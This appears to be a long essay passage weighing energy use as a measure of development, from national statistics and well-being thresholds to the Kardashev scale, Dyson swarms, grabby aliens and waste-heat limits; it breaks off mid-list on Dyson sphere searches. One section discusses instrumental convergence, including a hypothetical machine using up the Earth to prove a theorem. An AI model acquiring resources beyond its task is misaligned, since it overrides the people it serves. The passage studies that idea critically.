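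Some economists object that rich countries have merely moved their heavy industry abroad. If Britain closes a steelworks and imports the steel, British energy use falls, but the energy behind British consumption may not. *Untangling the Drivers of Energy Reduction in the UK Productive Sectors* (Hardt et al., 2018) examines this for Britain from 1997 to 2013. The largest savings came from industries using less energy per unit of output, and the second largest came from offshoring. Trade therefore explains a good part of the decline in some national figures. It can also raise a country's figure. Iceland ranks among the world's highest users of energy per person largely because it smelts aluminium for export.

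Offshoring cannot explain the decline for the world as a whole, because the global total already includes the energy used to make traded goods. The 57% fall must come from better technology, a shift towards goods and services that need less energy, or errors in measuring GDP over 75 years. The first two are what White meant by the efficiency of the means, so a defender of his law can accept the figures, which are a bigger problem for anyone who measures development by energy use alone.

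### Where health and well-being stop rising

Robert Jackson, an earth scientist at Stanford, and colleagues compared energy use with nine measures of well-being in 140 countries in *Human Well-Being and Per Capita Energy Use* (2022). The measures included life expectancy, infant mortality, food supply, access to electricity and happiness. Most improved steeply as energy use rose from very low levels, then flattened out between 10 and 75 gigajoules per person per year. Air quality did not follow this pattern. The top of that range is about 2,400 watts per person, which is close to the present world average and roughly a quarter of what Americans use.

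The energy scholar Vaclav Smil had reached a similar result in *Energy at the Crossroads* (2003). He found that gains in quality of life slow down between 40 and 70 gigajoules per person and practically cease above 110. Smil also argued that energy use beyond a basic minimum has little to do with political freedom, since people established modern democratic institutions while using a fraction of today's energy. He accepts that energy has been important in history, and Morris relies on his data for how much wood and straw people burned. But he objects to treating more energy as a good in itself, because it may be wasted or used for weapons.

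Past societies show that using enough energy to reach the range where Jackson's measures flatten out does not guarantee the health that goes with it today. Morris estimates that Japan in 1900 used about 49,000 kilocalories per person per day, or 75 gigajoules a year, but life expectancy there was about 44 years. His figure includes food and raw materials, which modern energy statistics leave out, so the comparable number would be lower, though probably still within that range. Japan in 1900 had no antibiotics and few vaccines. The medical knowledge gained since then is a large part of why people in countries that use so little energy can now live so long.

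In *Prosperity in the very long run*, Morris makes the broader claim that every definition of prosperity rests on energy, because nobody can enjoy wealth, health or religion without about 2,000 kilocalories of food a day. This shows that people need some energy, but not that a person with 230,000 kilocalories is better off than one with 104,000. The Hoover Institution's summary of the paper avoids this problem by also including how efficiently people use energy and the range of purposes they can use it for, which brings Morris back to White's two-part law.

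### The objection to ranking societies

Many anthropologists reject ranking societies on any single scale. The best-known example of such a scale is the sequence of band, tribe, chiefdom and state, which Elman Service proposed in 1962. *Scaling human sociopolitical complexity* explains that critics objected to it for reducing an enormous diversity of societies to four classes and arranging these in an evolutionary order. Other researchers still find the sequence useful because it captures real differences in population, territory and institutions.

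One complaint about ranking societies is that it implies some peoples are better than others. Morris answers that social development is not a yardstick of moral worth. He writes that it makes sense to call modern Japan more developed than medieval Japan, because it has cars, hospitals and computerised factories that medieval Japan lacked, but that this implies nothing about whether its people are wiser or happier. A measure can correlate closely with a society's size and power without measuring its worth. His reply works as long as people keep to this distinction, but in practice the word "advanced" makes the distinction easy to forget.

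The other complaint is that a single number discards information, and Morris's reply does not answer it. Currie is broadly sympathetic to the index but observes that it cannot show whether societies reached the same score by different routes, or help determine why the industrial revolution, the largest change in the series, happened. In the Seshat data, for example, the Inca Empire in 1500 had an overall score close to that of Kansai around 450, but it reached that score through its size and had far weaker information systems.

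### The range over which energy separates societies

Energy use per person works best as a measure of development when the differences between pre-industrial societies are large. The estimates of 4,000 kilocalories a day for foragers, 12,000 for Egyptians and 31,000 for Romans differ by much more than their likely errors, and their order agrees with what archaeologists know about these societies' towns, trade and institutions. Energy use per person also separates agrarian societies from industrial ones.

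Energy use is a poor measure of how Western societies developed between the Roman Empire and the age of coal. Morris estimates that the Western core used 31,000 kilocalories per person per day in 100 CE and 32,000 in 1700, a difference smaller than his margin of error for the 1700 figure alone. By 1700 Europeans had printing presses, telescopes, ocean-going ships and calculus, advances that the two energy figures barely reflect.

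Energy use per person also fails as a measure of development among industrial societies. The Western core used 92,000 kilocalories per person a day (about 4,500 watts) in 1900, and Japan used 104,000 in 2000, only 13% more. Antibiotics, jet aircraft, nuclear power and the computer all appeared between those dates. Energy use tracks well-being only up to roughly 75 to 110 gigajoules per person a year, or 50,000 to 70,000 kilocalories a day. Morris's figures suggest that it had stopped tracking technology by about 1900.

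## Whether a superintelligence would want more energy

In human societies, energy use stopped tracking technology around 1900. It could still identify the most advanced civilisations if more capable ones reliably used more energy. If they don't, the ranking could be badly wrong, because a superintelligence that ran on a few megawatts would score lower on the Kardashev index than ancient Rome. No one has observed a superintelligence choosing its energy supply, so the evidence consists of arguments about goals, engineering estimates and models of how civilisations spread.

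### Resources as a means to other ends

An AI system may have a reason to acquire resources even if its goal has nothing to do with them. Omohundro argued this for self-improving systems in *The Basic AI Drives* (2008). *Rational agents have universal drives* (Self-Aware Systems, 2013), a later restatement, gives the example of a robot built to play chess. The robot needs computing power to choose its moves, and it could use money to buy chess books and hire tutors. It also benefits from getting these resources early, because it can use them for longer and keep rivals from taking them first.

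In 2012 Nick Bostrom developed the idea into the instrumental convergence thesis, the claim that agents with very different final goals will tend to pursue some of the same means. The AI pioneer Marvin Minsky had suggested an extreme case, in which a machine uses up the Earth to build supercomputers to help it prove the Riemann hypothesis, a mathematical conjecture.

The argument gives an agent a reason to want more resources, but the effort of getting and using them can outweigh that reason. Extra computation usually brings diminishing returns, as it does in training language models. If each further improvement takes ten times the energy of the last, an agent with other uses for its effort will stop at some point, unless it can get energy with almost no effort. Omohundro also expected agents to have a drive to use resources efficiently, which lowers consumption when the task is fixed.

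An AI's goals can also include limits. Responsible Intelligent Systems' *The fantasies around "basic AI drives"* (2018), a critical blog post, interprets Omohundro as describing systems whose goals always justify the means. An AI that also cared about people's property would not rob a bank to pay for chess lessons. LessWrong Wiki's *Basic AI drives* mentions a rarer exception, an AI whose goal is to use as few resources as possible.

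### The cost of expansion

If expansion is cheap enough, even a weak reason to expand could be sufficient. Armstrong and Sandberg (2013), in *Eternity in six hours*, estimated what it would cost to send self-copying probes to every galaxy within reach. Their plan starts by taking apart the planet Mercury to build a Dyson swarm, a cloud of separate solar collectors around the Sun. It rests on five assumptions:

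- The work begins with one square kilometre of solar panels on Mercury.
- A third of the sunlight that the collectors catch becomes useful energy at Mercury.
- A tenth of that energy launches material into space, at about 9 million joules per kilogram, and the rest goes into processing or is lost.
- Turning the material into collectors and placing them in orbit takes five years.
- Half of the planet's mass is suitable for collectors.

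The first square kilometre of collectors would receive about 9 gigawatts of sunlight. On these assumptions, that could power the launch of 33 kilograms of material a second, enough over five years to build about 670 square kilometres of new collectors. If every round multiplied the area that much, the collectors would surround the Sun after six rounds. Armstrong and Sandberg calculate that dismantling the whole planet would take 31 years and 85 days, with most of the mass leaving in the last four years. The finished collectors would have an average thickness of half a millimetre of iron.

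Heat probably rules out such a fast schedule, and Armstrong and Sandberg mention cooling the core as a worry. Pulling Mercury apart takes at least 1.8 × 10^30 joules, and ten times as much if only a tenth of the energy goes into lifting. If that larger amount arrived over the final four years of the schedule and a tenth of it turned to heat on the planet, the surface would reach about 7,600 kelvins, hotter than the surface of the Sun. Keeping the surface at 1,000 kelvins would stretch the work to more than 10,000 years, which is still short compared with the age of a galaxy.

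The swarm would then power electromagnetic launchers. Each probe carries a 30-gram machine that can copy itself, plus a rocket to slow it down on arrival. The launch times in the table assume that the swarm delivers a third of the Sun's output and that the launchers waste half of what they receive:

| Rocket | Mass of one probe | Speed (share of light speed) | Galaxies within reach | Launch energy (joules) | Launch time |
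|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fission | 35 tonnes | 50% | 116 million | 1.1 × 10^29 | 30 minutes |
| Fusion | 15 tonnes | 80% | 762 million | 1.4 × 10^30 | 6 hours |
| Antimatter | 5 kilograms | 99% | 4.1 billion | 5.3 × 10^29 | 2.3 hours |

If the copying machine weighed 500 tonnes, like a 1980 design, the launches would take about 900 to 11,000 years. Armstrong and Sandberg consider their assumptions about dust and rocket efficiency the most vulnerable. If large dust particles were ten times as common in intergalactic space, reaching beyond the nearest galaxies would be difficult.

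Expansion needs little energy, which weakens the link with energy use as well as supporting it. A civilisation in no hurry could spread the fusion launches over a million years, which would take about 9 × 10^16 watts, or a Kardashev index of 1.09. It could start colonising hundreds of millions of galaxies while using a tiny fraction of one star's power. *Preliminary Notes on Colonizing the Universe* (2026) accepts that the probes would need little energy and asks what they would do after they arrive, which mostly determines how much energy they would use.

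### Why a few expanders could be enough

Armstrong and Sandberg argue that somebody would probably expand even if most members of a civilisation did not want to. A religious group might want to settle other galaxies, or a persecuted group might want to escape. The majority might then send probes first to stop them. A civilisation might also spread to survive a disaster at home, or to keep others from seizing galaxies that they could later use against it. Universal restraint is hard to explain because the explanation has to cover every group in every civilisation.

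*If Loud Aliens Explain Human Earliness, Quiet Aliens Are Also Rare* (Hanson, Martin and colleagues, 2021) models this kind of selection mathematically. It defines a grabby civilisation as one that expands at a fixed speed, visibly changes the space it controls, and lasts until another grabby civilisation displaces it. Its evidence is the date humanity appeared. If evolution has to complete n very unlikely steps, the chance that a planet completes them within a time T grows as T^n. With six such steps, a planet that stays habitable for ten times as long has a million times the chance. Many small stars will shine for trillions of years, so most advanced life should appear long after today.

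Hanson and colleagues explain humanity's early arrival by proposing that grabby civilisations will soon fill the universe, so a civilisation like ours can only arise before then. They estimate that grabby civilisations already control 40% to 50% of the universe's volume and expand at more than half the speed of light. In their model, astronomers see none of them because such fast expanders arrive soon after the first light from their territory, so they would already have taken over most places from which people could have seen them.

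In the model, even if only one civilisation in a thousand became grabby, its descendants would end up with nearly all the space. The other 999 would stay small, so a typical civilisation would use little energy even though a typical galaxy would belong to a grabby one.

Hanson and colleagues define grabby civilisations as ones that expand, so their model does not show that intelligence leads to expansion. The evidence for such civilisations is also indirect, since it comes from when humanity appeared and an estimate of how many hard steps evolution took. A civilisation could also visibly change a galaxy without using much power. *Autonomous AI-Cosmoindustry and the Quiet Expansion Filter* (2026) proposes that machines could spread while leaving only weak signs. In that case, the fact that astronomers see no expanding frontier would be much weaker evidence that nobody is expanding. Hanson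 and colleagues also allow for faint signs, and suggest searching the sky for faint circular borders.

### Energy capture as the aim

Some people regard growth in energy use as progress in itself. Prisco quotes Musk as saying that "any self-respecting civilization should at least reach Kardashev Type II". Supporters of effective accelerationism, a technology movement that began online in 2022, believe that thermodynamics already pushes life to capture ever more energy, and they want civilisation to continue in that direction up the Kardashev scale.

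*Competition for Survival and the Law of Maximum Entropy Production* (Han, Kataman-Kustwan and Bezryadin, 2026) offers some experimental support for the physics. The physicists suspended silver particles in alcohol and applied a high voltage, which made the particles link into chains that conducted electricity and gave off heat. When the physicists connected two vials to the same supply, usually only one formed a working chain, because that chain reduced the voltage left for the other. They connect this to the biologist Alfred Lotka's principle that natural selection favours organisms that capture the most useful energy, and suggest that a similar law drives civilisations up Kardashev's scale.

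The experiment shows that a structure can win by draining a supply that it shares with a rival. This supports the claim that competition favours heavy users, but it is weak evidence about a civilisation without rivals. Han and colleagues acknowledge that physicists have not generally accepted the principle of maximum entropy production. The silver chains only turned the energy into heat, so by Han and colleagues' measure a short circuit does better than a computer. Even a proven law about what survives would not show that people ought to want it. If progress simply means capturing energy, the Kardashev index measures progress by definition, so no evidence could count against the index.

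Wright told Prisco that Type II was "not a realistic or desirable goal for humanity". He said capturing all the Sun's power would take more material than the asteroid belt contains and could affect whether people can live on Earth. Armstrong and Sandberg's swarm would have about 70 times the mass of the belt.

### Small minds are faster

The larger a mind is, the longer signals take to cross it. Even at the speed of light, a signal would take 0.04 seconds to cross a mind the size of the Earth, about 6.4 minutes to cross a Dyson swarm at Mercury's distance from the Sun, and nearly 17 minutes to cross a sphere the size of the Earth's orbit. Fast nerve fibres carry a signal across a human brain in one or two thousandths of a second, so about 250,000 signals could cross a brain one after another in the time one takes to cross the Mercury swarm.

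How much signal delay matters depends on what the machine is for. Sandberg, Armstrong and Ćirković (2017), in *That is not dead which can eternal lie*, point out that delay has little effect on a civilisation whose parts can work independently, but greatly slows one that must update its whole state before each step. Delay therefore limits the size of a single tightly connected mind more than the size of a civilisation. A Dyson swarm could hold billions of small, fast minds instead of one large one and use just as much energy.

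In 2012 the futurist John Smart proposed the transcension hypothesis, that advanced civilisations move into ever smaller, denser and more efficient computers until they disappear from view, perhaps inside something like a black hole. According to Gurses, Smart considered efficiency and density better measures of a civilisation than power. The hypothesis fits the history of computing, in which smaller parts have been faster and used less energy. But efficiency is no reason to leave the rest of the galaxy alone, because an efficient civilisation could do even more with a second star. The hypothesis also requires every civilisation, and every group within it, to move into such computers instead of expanding, and Armstrong and Sandberg doubt that they would all agree to do so.

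The migration to the cold edge of the Galaxy that Ćirković and Bradbury predicted would make it hard for a civilisation to stay compact, because cold surfaces radiate so little heat. If two computers each had a radiator with the Earth's surface area, one at 3 kelvins would erase a hundred times as many bits per joule as one at 300 kelvins, but it would run three million times more slowly. Migration therefore suits a civilisation that wants the most computation from a fixed store of energy, but not one that needs answers quickly.

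Erasing information may take less energy near a black hole than at the edge of the Galaxy. Gurses notes that a black hole can be a colder heat sink than the background radiation. The one at the centre of the Milky Way has a temperature of about 10^-14 kelvins, although a machine that exploited such a low temperature would have to work extremely slowly.

### Goals that can be satisfied

A superintelligence's goal may require only a limited amount of energy. Jackson and colleagues found that most measures of well-being level off within a range of energy use that ends at about 2,400 watts per person. Supplying ten billion people at that rate would take 2.4 × 10^13 watts, or K = 0.74, barely above humanity's present 0.73. A superintelligence with only this goal could be vastly more intelligent than the people it served, and more intelligence would probably help it meet the goal with less energy.

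The usual reply is that extra resources can still make success more certain. A machine that has already reached its goal could build spare copies of itself, watch for asteroids and recheck its calculations. These precautions need not use many resources. If each copy has an independent one-in-a-thousand chance of failing, the chance of losing every copy is one in a million with two copies and one in a billion with three. Sandberg and colleagues cite a proof that a system can have some chance of lasting forever if its number of backups grows logarithmically, meaning more and more slowly.

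The amount of energy needed to insure against a hostile rival depends on how much the rival has. Two civilisations with modest goals could each keep acquiring galaxies because neither trusted the other to stop. Goals that can be fully satisfied therefore reliably limit energy use only where there are no rivals, or where the rivals are weak or trustworthy.

A civilisation could also choose stability because growth had become dangerous. The scientists Michael Wong and Stuart Bartlett suggested this in 2022 to explain why we have not seen aliens. They based their argument on cities, where some quantities grow faster than population. Such growth leads to an infinite demand for energy in a finite time, and only new inventions, each arriving sooner than the last, can postpone the crisis. In their account, a civilisation either collapses when it can no longer keep up or recognises the danger and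 gives up growth for balance.

By their argument, a civilisation confined to one planet has a strong motive for restraint. The argument is less convincing for a superintelligence that can expand to new stars and need not grow as human cities do. Armstrong and Sandberg's objection to transcension also applies, because a single civilisation that kept growing safely could fill the space that the cautious ones had left.

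### Waiting for a colder universe

Sandberg and colleagues suggest that the most capable civilisations could be almost completely idle while they wait for the universe to cool. The Landauer limit, the minimum energy needed to erase one bit, falls with temperature. The background radiation is now at 2.7 kelvins, and in about 1.4 trillion years it will reach a minimum of 2.7 × 10^-30 kelvins, set by the accelerating expansion of space. One joule is enough for 3.8 × 10^22 erasures at today's temperature and 3.9 × 10^52 at the minimum, so a civilisation that waited could perform about 10^30 times as many with the same energy.

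Once the universe has cooled to its final temperature, the energy in the Earth's mass would allow more computation than burning the entire observable universe would today. Sandberg and colleagues call waiting for this cooling aestivation, after the way some animals sleep through a hot summer. They offer it as an answer to the Fermi paradox, the puzzle of why we see no aliens. Old civilisations may have spread through space early and then gone quiet.

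The hypothesis holds only if some civilisations matured long before humanity, gained control of large volumes of space and solved their internal disputes. They must also be able to guard their territory for trillions of years while mostly dormant, and their dormancy must be nearly invisible. Sandberg and colleagues think that letting the stars burn would waste little, because a typical star radiates away only about 0.07% of its mass. But a dormant civilisation that valued every kilogram would want to stop galaxies from colliding and ejecting matter. Such engineering would be very visible, and astronomers have seen none.

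Bennett, Hanson and Riedel (2019), in *Comment on 'The aestivation hypothesis for resolving Fermi's paradox'*, replied that a civilisation can put its entropy into any matter that has not yet reached equilibrium, rather than sending it into the sky. Equilibrium is a uniform state in which no temperature differences remain to do work.

Suppose a civilisation has two one-kilogram blocks of iron, one at 600 kelvins and the other at 300. As heat flows from the hot block to the cold one, it can drive an engine that erases bits and moves their entropy into the cold block. The process ends when both blocks reach 450 kelvins. If each block takes 450 joules to warm by one kelvin, the pair can absorb the entropy of about 5.5 × 10^24 random bits. All the energy stays in the iron, so the temperature of the sky doesn't affect how many bits the civilisation can erase.

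For any store of matter, the maximum number of erasures is

N = (S_max − S) / (k ln 2)

where S is its entropy now, S_max is the most it could hold at the same energy, and k is Boltzmann's constant. Today's universe is far from equilibrium, with hot stars surrounded by cold space, so a civilisation could erase enormous numbers of bits now without giving up any later gain. Bennett and colleagues conclude that waiting pays only after it has taken control of all the matter it can reach and brought that matter to equilibrium. From then on, Sandberg and colleagues' reasoning would apply, at least in a simple model.

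The reply removes the main reason for sleeping now and adds a reason to expand, because even matter with no fuel value would be worth having. A civilisation with enough inert matter could build containers to trap some of the background radiation while it was still relatively warm. As the sky outside cooled, the temperature difference would supply work.

Neither side's physics, however, implies that a civilisation would shine brightly. Bennett and colleagues warn that releasing entropy into space too early wastes what a civilisation could have gained later. To avoid that loss, a civilisation would store its waste entropy for as long as it could, so it could be very active and still radiate little heat.

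### Energy owned and energy spent

A patient civilisation could control a great deal of energy and use very little of it. The instrumental argument for acquiring resources mainly supports owning them, because an unused reserve keeps future options open. The Kardashev index, however, measures only the energy a civilisation uses each second. Kardashev's original definition, as quoted by Gurses, blurs this difference by describing a Type III civilisation as "in possession of" energy on the scale of its galaxy.

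Sandberg and colleagues give an extreme example, a civilisation that owns a supercluster of galaxies and computes at 10^-8 kelvins. It would use about 10^10 watts, similar to a large power plant, which gives it a Kardashev index of 0.4, lower than humanity's. At that rate it would take 5.7 × 10^44 years to use up its ordinary matter, and protons may decay long before then. If it had to use up that matter within 10^33 years, it would need 5.7 × 10^21 watts, which would still raise its index to only 1.58.

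A less exotic case is Armstrong and Sandberg's "police probes", which a civilisation could station in every galaxy to stop anyone else from settling there, even if it had no wish to use the galaxies itself. It would control a vast territory but might use only as much power as the probes needed to keep watch.

Whether the owners of energy use it heavily now or save it depends first on how much they value the future. If a civilisation discounts later computation at a constant yearly rate, waiting 1.4 trillion years for a 10^30-fold gain is worthwhile only if that rate is below about 5 × 10^-11. At 1% a year, the gain would be worth almost nothing. Sandberg and colleagues reply that a mind that can switch itself off does not experience the delay, and that a mature civilisation faces few risks that would justify discounting. The question remains open because an AI's attitude to time depends on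 its goals, which intelligence alone does not determine.

Competition affects energy use as well as expansion. Hanson has argued that settlers who hop from star to star will evolve to expand quickly and leave nothing useful behind, because the fastest colonies get the next star. Armstrong and Sandberg answer that probes launched directly at distant galaxies need only about two generations to reach every star. With so few generations, there is little chance to evolve, so the founders' plans, including a plan to save energy, could survive. Saving energy is therefore possible for a single coordinated civilisation but not for rivals in a race.

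The most important physical question is whether a civilisation can turn ordinary mass into energy efficiently. If it can, it loses little by leaving its stars alone for billions of years. Otherwise, most of a star's usable energy escapes as light unless it is collected, so even a patient civilisation would have good reason to surround its stars with collectors. It would then give off waste heat on the scale of a star unless it could store most of the energy it collected.

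## Whether energy use keeps growing

Forecasts that humanity will climb the Kardashev scale usually assume that energy use grows by a fixed percentage each year. In 1964, Kardashev assumed 1% growth and calculated that humanity's energy use would match the Sun's output in about 3,200 years. Gurovich (2026), in *Kardashev's Conundrum*, tested the fixed-percentage assumption against annual world energy figures from 1965 to 2024.

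The figures come from Our World in Data and rise from 4.95 × 10^12 to 2.02 × 10^13 watts. Gurovich, an astronomer in Argentina, fitted them with a curve that grows by 2.01% a year and with a straight line that adds 2.44 × 10^11 watts a year. Each accounts for 98.7% of the variation in the data. The line scored 5.5 points better on a statistical test of how well each would predict new data, but the standard error was about 18, so the data give no real reason to prefer either.

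A steady 1% fits far worse, and Gurovich rejects it. He acknowledges that his margin of error on the 2.01%, plus or minus 0.03, is too narrow, because growth in one year tends to resemble growth in the year before. Another way of counting nuclear and renewable energy gives 1.85%. Neither point supports the 1% figure. But Kardashev chose 1% as a cautious assumption, and his paper also cited a projection of 3% to 4%. If growth were faster than he assumed, a civilisation would only reach Type II sooner.

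### Extending the curves

The two fits agree about the past sixty years and disagree enormously about the future. The table starts from 2.02 × 10^13 watts in 2024 and adds three other growth rates for comparison:

| Growth in world energy use | Years to 10^16 watts | Years to the Sun's output |
|---|---|---|
| 7% a year | 90 | 450 |
| 2.01% a year (Gurovich's curve) | 310 | 1,500 |
| 1.4% a year (average for 2015–2025) | 440 | 2,200 |
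| 1% a year (Kardashev's assumption) | 620 | 3,100 |
| 2.44 × 10^11 watts a year (Gurovich's line) | 41,000 | 1.6 × 10^15 |

On the straight line, humanity would need more than 100,000 times the present age of the universe to match the Sun's energy output, and the Sun will have died long before then. On the curve, it would take about 1,500 years. Gurovich's text says roughly 3,500 years, but his table gives the year 3547. Gurovich rules out the curve on physical grounds, mainly waste heat, and concludes that no realistic path leads to Type II, a result he calls Kardashev's Conundrum.

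Gurovich describes energy growth as "sub-exponential", meaning slower than any constant percentage, but in his own test a straight line and an exponential curve fit sixty years of data equally well. That result cannot show which pattern energy use will follow over the next thousand years. He also objects that constant percentage growth cannot reproduce the drops in world energy use in years such as 2009 and 2020, but his straight line cannot reproduce them either.

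More data should soon show whether the curve or the line fits better. Starting from the 2024 figure, the curve reaches 3.4 × 10^13 watts in 2050 and the line reaches 2.65 × 10^13. Growth over the last decade fits the line better. World energy supply rose 15% between 2015 and 2025, about what the line implies, while growth of 2.01% a year would have produced a 22% rise. But the pandemic reduced demand during that decade, and no known law keeps the yearly increase at 2.44 × 10^11 watts.

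Such trends can change quickly. In 1975 von Hoerner assumed 7% annual growth, which matched the data of the time, but growth has since slowed to about 2% (Haqq-Misra, Vidal and Profitiliotis, *Projections of Earth's technosphere*, 2024). Jonathan Jiang and colleagues used a model with limits on each energy source to estimate that humanity will reach 10^16 watts in 2371 (reported in Centauri Dreams, *Toward Kardashev Type I*, 2022). That implies average growth of about 1.8% a year. The later forecast by Jiang and Das, 2.03 × 10^17 watts in 2271, requires 3.8% a year, more than twice the rate of the past decade.

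Energy use cannot grow by a constant percentage indefinitely, even if a civilisation leaves its planet. At 2.01% a year, a civilisation using all of the Sun's output would need the output of the whole Milky Way about 1,260 years later. Light takes about 100,000 years to cross the Galaxy, so the civilisation could not reach most of those stars in time. Gurovich is therefore right that exponential growth must end, but his data don't show whether it will end before or after a civilisation reaches Type II.

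### Dividing energy by Bitcoin's hash rate

Gurovich's remedy is to replace power with a ratio:

B = P / H

P is world energy production in watts, and H is the hash rate of the Bitcoin network. Bitcoin miners run computers that guess answers to a numerical puzzle, and the network rewards whoever finds a solution. Each guess is one hash. The software adjusts the puzzle's difficulty so that somebody solves it about every ten minutes, which lets anyone estimate the total number of guesses from public records.

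The hash rate rose from about 7 million hashes a second in 2009 to 6.2 × 10^20 in 2024. B therefore fell from about 2 million joules per hash to 3.3 × 10^-8, a drop of roughly 14 orders of magnitude. World energy use changed by only about 30% over the same period, so the fall in B is almost entirely due to the rise in the hash rate.

B responds to gains in efficiency, which power alone ignores. Gurovich chose Bitcoin because its record of computation is public, continuous and hard to fake. But the ratio mixes the efficiency of mining machines with their number, as rewriting it makes clear:

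B = ε / f

Here ε is the energy per hash and f is the share of the world's energy that goes into mining. If the price of Bitcoin collapsed and miners switched off half their identical machines, B would double even though no computer had become less efficient. If more people started mining with old machines, B would fall. The chips that do most of the mining can do nothing else, so H also leaves out scientific computing, AI and almost everything else people use computers for.

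Gurovich redefines Type II as the point where B approaches the minimum energy per hash allowed by the Landauer limit. Because B equals ε / f, even with perfect machines it would reach that minimum only if humanity spent all its energy on mining Bitcoin. He accepts that another denominator, such as the world's total FLOP per second, would give a different history. Gurses's index avoids most of these problems by using the energy per operation directly.

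### The heat limit on a planet

Gurovich's case against the exponential curve depends on heat. A planet has to radiate its waste heat into space, just as a Dyson sphere does. Solving the radiation formula for temperature, and ignoring the faint background radiation, gives

T = (P / (A × σ))^(1/4)

P is the total power that the planet must shed, A its surface area and σ the Stefan–Boltzmann constant. The Earth absorbs about 1.2 × 10^17 watts of sunlight over 5.1 × 10^14 square metres, or 235 watts per square metre, and the formula gives a radiating temperature of 254 kelvins. Suppose that people add 10^16 watts from nuclear fusion, enough for Type I on Sagan's scale:

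1. The total rises from 1.2 × 10^17 to 1.3 × 10^17 watts, a factor of 1.083.
2. The fourth root of 1.083 is 1.020, so the temperature rises by 2%.
3. Two per cent of 254 kelvins is about 5 kelvins.

The Earth's surface, at about 288 kelvins, is warmer than the planet's radiating temperature because the atmosphere traps heat. If the atmosphere stayed the same, the surface would warm by nearly 6 kelvins. Waste heat is negligible at present. *Waste Heat and Habitability* (Balbi and Lingam, 2024) puts it at 0.04 watts per square metre, compared with 2.7 from the greenhouse gases people have added.

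Balbi and Lingam consider two dangerous levels of warming. A fast rise of about 6 kelvins might cause biodiversity to collapse worldwide, according to an earlier modelling study. A rise of about 42 kelvins could start a "moist greenhouse", in which a planet gradually loses its water. By Balbi and Lingam's formula, it takes about 10^16 watts to warm the planet by 6 kelvins and about 9 × 10^16 watts to warm it by 42. They conclude that growth in energy use of around 1% a year makes an Earth-like planet uninhabitable within about 1,000 years.

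That period starts with industrialisation, around 1800 for humanity. If energy use grew by 1% a year from 2024, it would reach the 6-kelvin mark in about 620 years and the 42-kelvin mark in about 840. At 2.01% a year, it would take about 310 and 420 years. If energy use followed Gurovich's straight line, it would take about 41,000 years to reach even the 6-kelvin mark.

These dates change little with the details, because exponential growth quickly overtakes any saving. If engineers cut the heat from each unit of energy to a tenth, growth at 2.01% a year would cancel the benefit in about 115 years. The model leaves out changes in the atmosphere, which Balbi and Lingam expect to make the warming worse.

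Balbi and Lingam also calculate that a civilisation confined to its planet could reach a Kardashev index of at most 0.85 to 0.9, but this limit conflicts with their own formula for warming. The formula gives a warming of only about 0.6 kelvins at an index of 0.9 (10^15 watts), and it puts the two danger points at indices of about 1.0 and 1.1.

Solar power adds less heat, because the Earth already absorbs most of the sunlight that reaches it. Dark panels warm the planet only by absorbing the roughly 30% of sunlight that it would otherwise reflect. If ideal panels turned all the light they absorbed into useful energy, generating 10^16 watts would warm the surface by about 1.8 kelvins instead of nearly 6. Real panels convert only part of the light, so they would have to cover more ground and would add more heat for the same output.

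The supply of sunlight on Earth is also limited. Covering the whole planet with perfect solar panels would supply about 1.7 × 10^17 watts, an index of 1.12. Jiang and Das's threshold for 2271 is 2.03 × 10^17 watts, so the rest would have to come from nuclear reactions or from space. If people used the full amount on Earth and none of it came from sunlight the planet already receives, the surface would warm by about 80 kelvins.

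### Growth that stops or leaves the planet

Balbi and Lingam describe three outcomes for a civilisation whose energy use grows exponentially. It can continue until it destroys its habitat, slow or stop that growth, or move its industry into space. They also mention blocking some sunlight. Offsetting 10^16 watts of heat this way would mean blocking about a twelfth of the sunlight that the Earth absorbs, and more as energy use grew.

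Moving industry off the Earth is the best way around the heat limit. A factory orbiting the Sun radiates its heat into space without warming the Earth, and factories on an uninhabited planet have no biosphere to harm. The limit applies only to energy used on Earth, so a civilisation that spread out its collectors and radiators could pass Type I safely. At 2.01% growth, humanity would have about three centuries to move most new energy use off the planet. Balbi and Lingam leave open whether a civilisation could do this before heat or some other crisis stopped it.

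A civilisation could also spread through space without using much more power. Haqq-Misra and colleagues compare ten scenarios for the Earth's technosphere, meaning all its technology and infrastructure, 1,000 years from now. They record the energy each one uses and the size of the region it can draw resources from. Today's technosphere uses about 6 × 10^20 joules a year. Some of the scenarios are:

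| Scenario | Region | Energy use compared with today |
|---|---|---|
| Living with the Land | Earth | one-twentieth |
| Golden Age | Venus to Neptune | 1.3 times |
| Out of Eden | Mercury to the edge of the solar wind | 3 times |
| Sword of Damocles | Venus to the Kuiper belt, beyond Neptune | 33 times |
| Deus Ex Machina | Mercury to the edge of the solar wind | 17,000 times |

Of the ten scenarios, only Deus Ex Machina exceeds Type I. In it, artificial intelligences expand through the solar system and energy use grows by 1% a year. Out of Eden covers the same region with a small fraction of the energy. By Gurovich's count, energy use keeps growing in four scenarios, is stable in three, has collapsed in two and oscillates in one.

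The researchers built the scenarios by combining possible political, economic, social and technological conditions and discarding the inconsistent combinations. The scenarios therefore show that a large civilisation with modest energy use is conceivable, but these counts don't measure how likely it is. Humans and the Earth's biosphere survive in all ten, which Haqq-Misra and colleagues recognise as a possible bias. A companion paper, *Projections of Earth's Technosphere* (2025), adds that alien technology may have little or nothing in common with ours, in which case the Earth would be a poor guide to it.

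Haqq-Misra and colleagues also argue that Kardashev's types are upper limits that no civilisation living on starlight can quite reach, because converting energy always involves losses. This is true but hardly affects the index, because a civilisation that captured half of a star's output would score only 0.03 less than one that captured all of it. It would also be almost as easy to detect.

Gurovich cites these losses, the heat limit and his own statistics as three independent arguments against a civilisation reaching Type II. Together they are weaker than he suggests. His statistics do not rule out exponential growth, so he needs the heat limit to do that, and the heat limit does not apply to industry in space. The losses would still allow a civilisation to come very close to Type II. He concedes that expansion beyond the Earth could restore exponential growth, and that is the case that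 matters for reaching Type II.

### Searching for waste heat

Astronomers can look for civilisations whose energy use kept growing. A Dyson sphere at 300 kelvins would glow most brightly at an infrared wavelength of about 10 micrometres, where ordinary stars are faint. A civilisation that used much of its galaxy's starlight should therefore make the galaxy unusually bright in the infrared. In 2015 Griffith and colleagues searched for this in data on about 100,000 galaxies from WISE, an infrared space telescope, and found no strong candidate.

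Project Hephaistos, based at Uppsala University, searches for Dyson spheres around single stars in our own galaxy. An earlier study by the project examined more than 100 million stars and concluded that, for the kinds of sphere easiest to detect, at most about one star in 100,000 could have one. In the next, Suazo, Zackrisson and colleagues (2024), in *Project Hephaistos*, looked for individual candidates among some 5 million stars within about 1,000 light-years:

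1. They kept about 320,000 stars that WISE had detected at both 12 and 22 micrometres.
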